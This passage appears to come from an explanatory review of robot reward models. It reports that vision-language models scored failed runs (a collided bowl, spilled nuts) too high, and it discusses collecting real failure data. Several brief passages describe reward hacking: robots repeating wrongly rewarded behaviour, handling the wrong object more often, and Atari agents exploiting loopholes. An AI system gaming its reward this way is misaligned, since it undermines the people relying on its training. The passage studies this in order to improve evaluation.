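These figures show that the models often disagree with people, but not that they score runs too high, because scoring a good run too low would cause the same ranking error as scoring a bad run too high. The direct evidence of overly high scores comes from example videos. In one, a robot had to lift a lid and put it on the table without hitting a bowl. It hit the bowl, and all three models still gave it high scores. In another, nuts spilled outside the plate while the scores from ReWiND and GVL kept rising. *RoboReward* (Lee, Wagenmaker and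 colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, Google's vision-language model for robots, scored some runs too high and others too low.

Tian and colleagues ranked the runs by adding up each model's scores over the whole run, which may also account for some of the disagreement. Suppose one robot nearly finishes early and then spoils its work, with frame scores of 0, 80, 80 and 20, while another works steadily to a perfect finish, with scores of 0, 20, 50 and 100. The spoiled run ranks higher, with a total of 180 against 170, even though every individual score is sensible. The hardest category, tool use, has only 47 tasks, so the differences between models there may be due to chance.

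### What real failures added

The researchers gave GVL examples of failure before it scored each run, to test whether they improved its accuracy. Written descriptions made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, such as picking up and pushing objects, where the failures were easy to see. On pouring and tool use, the videos helped only when they came with a score for every moment, and accuracy then rose by about 10%.

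GPT-5, rather than a person, supplied those moment-by-moment scores. It generated ten sets for each pair of runs, and the researchers kept one that ranked the pair as the human evaluator had. The examples also came from the same tasks as the test runs, so the gains apply in the favourable case where somebody has already recorded and judged failures at that task.

This experiment only indirectly supports the claim that too few failures in training caused the errors. A direct test would train the same model with and without real failures, which nobody did here. The explanation also fits GPT-5 less well than the other two models, because its training data presumably included many accidents. Tian and colleagues reply that general footage is no substitute for robot failures that people have judged.

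They also consider the alternative of having a reward model estimate its own uncertainty so that the robot can be cautious, much as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed. They object that engineers can't measure how often a model rewards failures without failures to test it on. That is a good argument for collecting some, although a test set could be much smaller than a training set.

Their recommendations go well beyond the experiment. They want companies and laboratories to release failure datasets as large as today's demonstration datasets, and to develop better ways to simulate failures. They also call for more evaluation sites like RoboArena, and for benchmarks in which people score every moment of a run. The results make these proposals plausible but don't show how many failures would be enough.

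### Independent tests and artificial failures

*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) provides the closest thing to an independent test, and it cites Tian and colleagues' findings. Liang, Lin and colleagues tested 27 reward models on 1,117 videos of real robots. Their tests included robots that moved without achieving anything, broke one of the task's conditions, or achieved a goal and then undid it.

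The best models ranked whole runs well enough to choose between them or filter out bad ones. This result is more encouraging than the tool-use figures, though the videos and measures were different. Moment-by-moment scores were less reliable because they followed how far along the run seemed more closely than what the robot had achieved. The rising scores for the robot that spilled nuts fit this pattern. None of the models indicated when the camera had missed the decisive moment.

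A reward model needs to be better for reinforcement learning than for sorting finished videos, because the robot will find and repeat any behaviour the model wrongly rewards. In work that Liang and colleagues cite, training a robot against a fixed learned reward raised both its success rate and the number of times it handled the wrong object.

Artificial failures take less effort to produce than real ones. Lee and colleagues made them from successful recordings, either by pairing a video with an instruction the robot had not followed or by cutting the video short. They tested 22 vision-language models on 2,831 recordings, and no model was best at every kind of task. Two models they had trained with the artificial failures came first and fourth. On a real robot, the larger of the two gave better rewards than Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 but worse ones than a person.

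However, cutting a successful video short never produces an example of a spill or a collision. Liang and colleagues found that the RoboReward model was good at filtering finished runs but worse than any other model at detecting when a robot undid its own progress. One would expect this weakness if its training examples seldom showed such reversals. The finding supports Tian and colleagues' view that artificial failures can't fully replace real ones.

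### Showing failure without causing it

Staging real failures can cause the damage that ReQueST was designed to avoid. For example, a robot that drops a porcelain cup to record a failure breaks the cup. Comparisons during training have the same drawback, because a real arm would have to act out each loophole before a person could reject it, as the Atari agents did on screen. ReQueST can find some loopholes in hypothetical behaviour generated by its model, but only those the model can depict.

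Tian and colleagues mainly want people to stop discarding the failures that already happen in testing and everyday use. The DROID collectors, for example, unintentionally recorded thousands of them. Showing someone a recording of a past failure is safe, and comparing two failures shows which is worse. Careful demonstrations don't provide that information, and with ReQueST's three labels the designer has to guess it.

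Ordinary testing usually produces many recordings of minor failures, such as dropped cups, but few of serious ones, such as injured cyclists. A learned model is therefore more likely to depict the worst dangers wrongly. Engineers can stage some of these dangers with harmless substitutes, such as a dummy on a bicycle. Where they can't, the robot can still keep away from what it doesn't recognise and ask about it from a distance, although it will then also avoid many harmless things.
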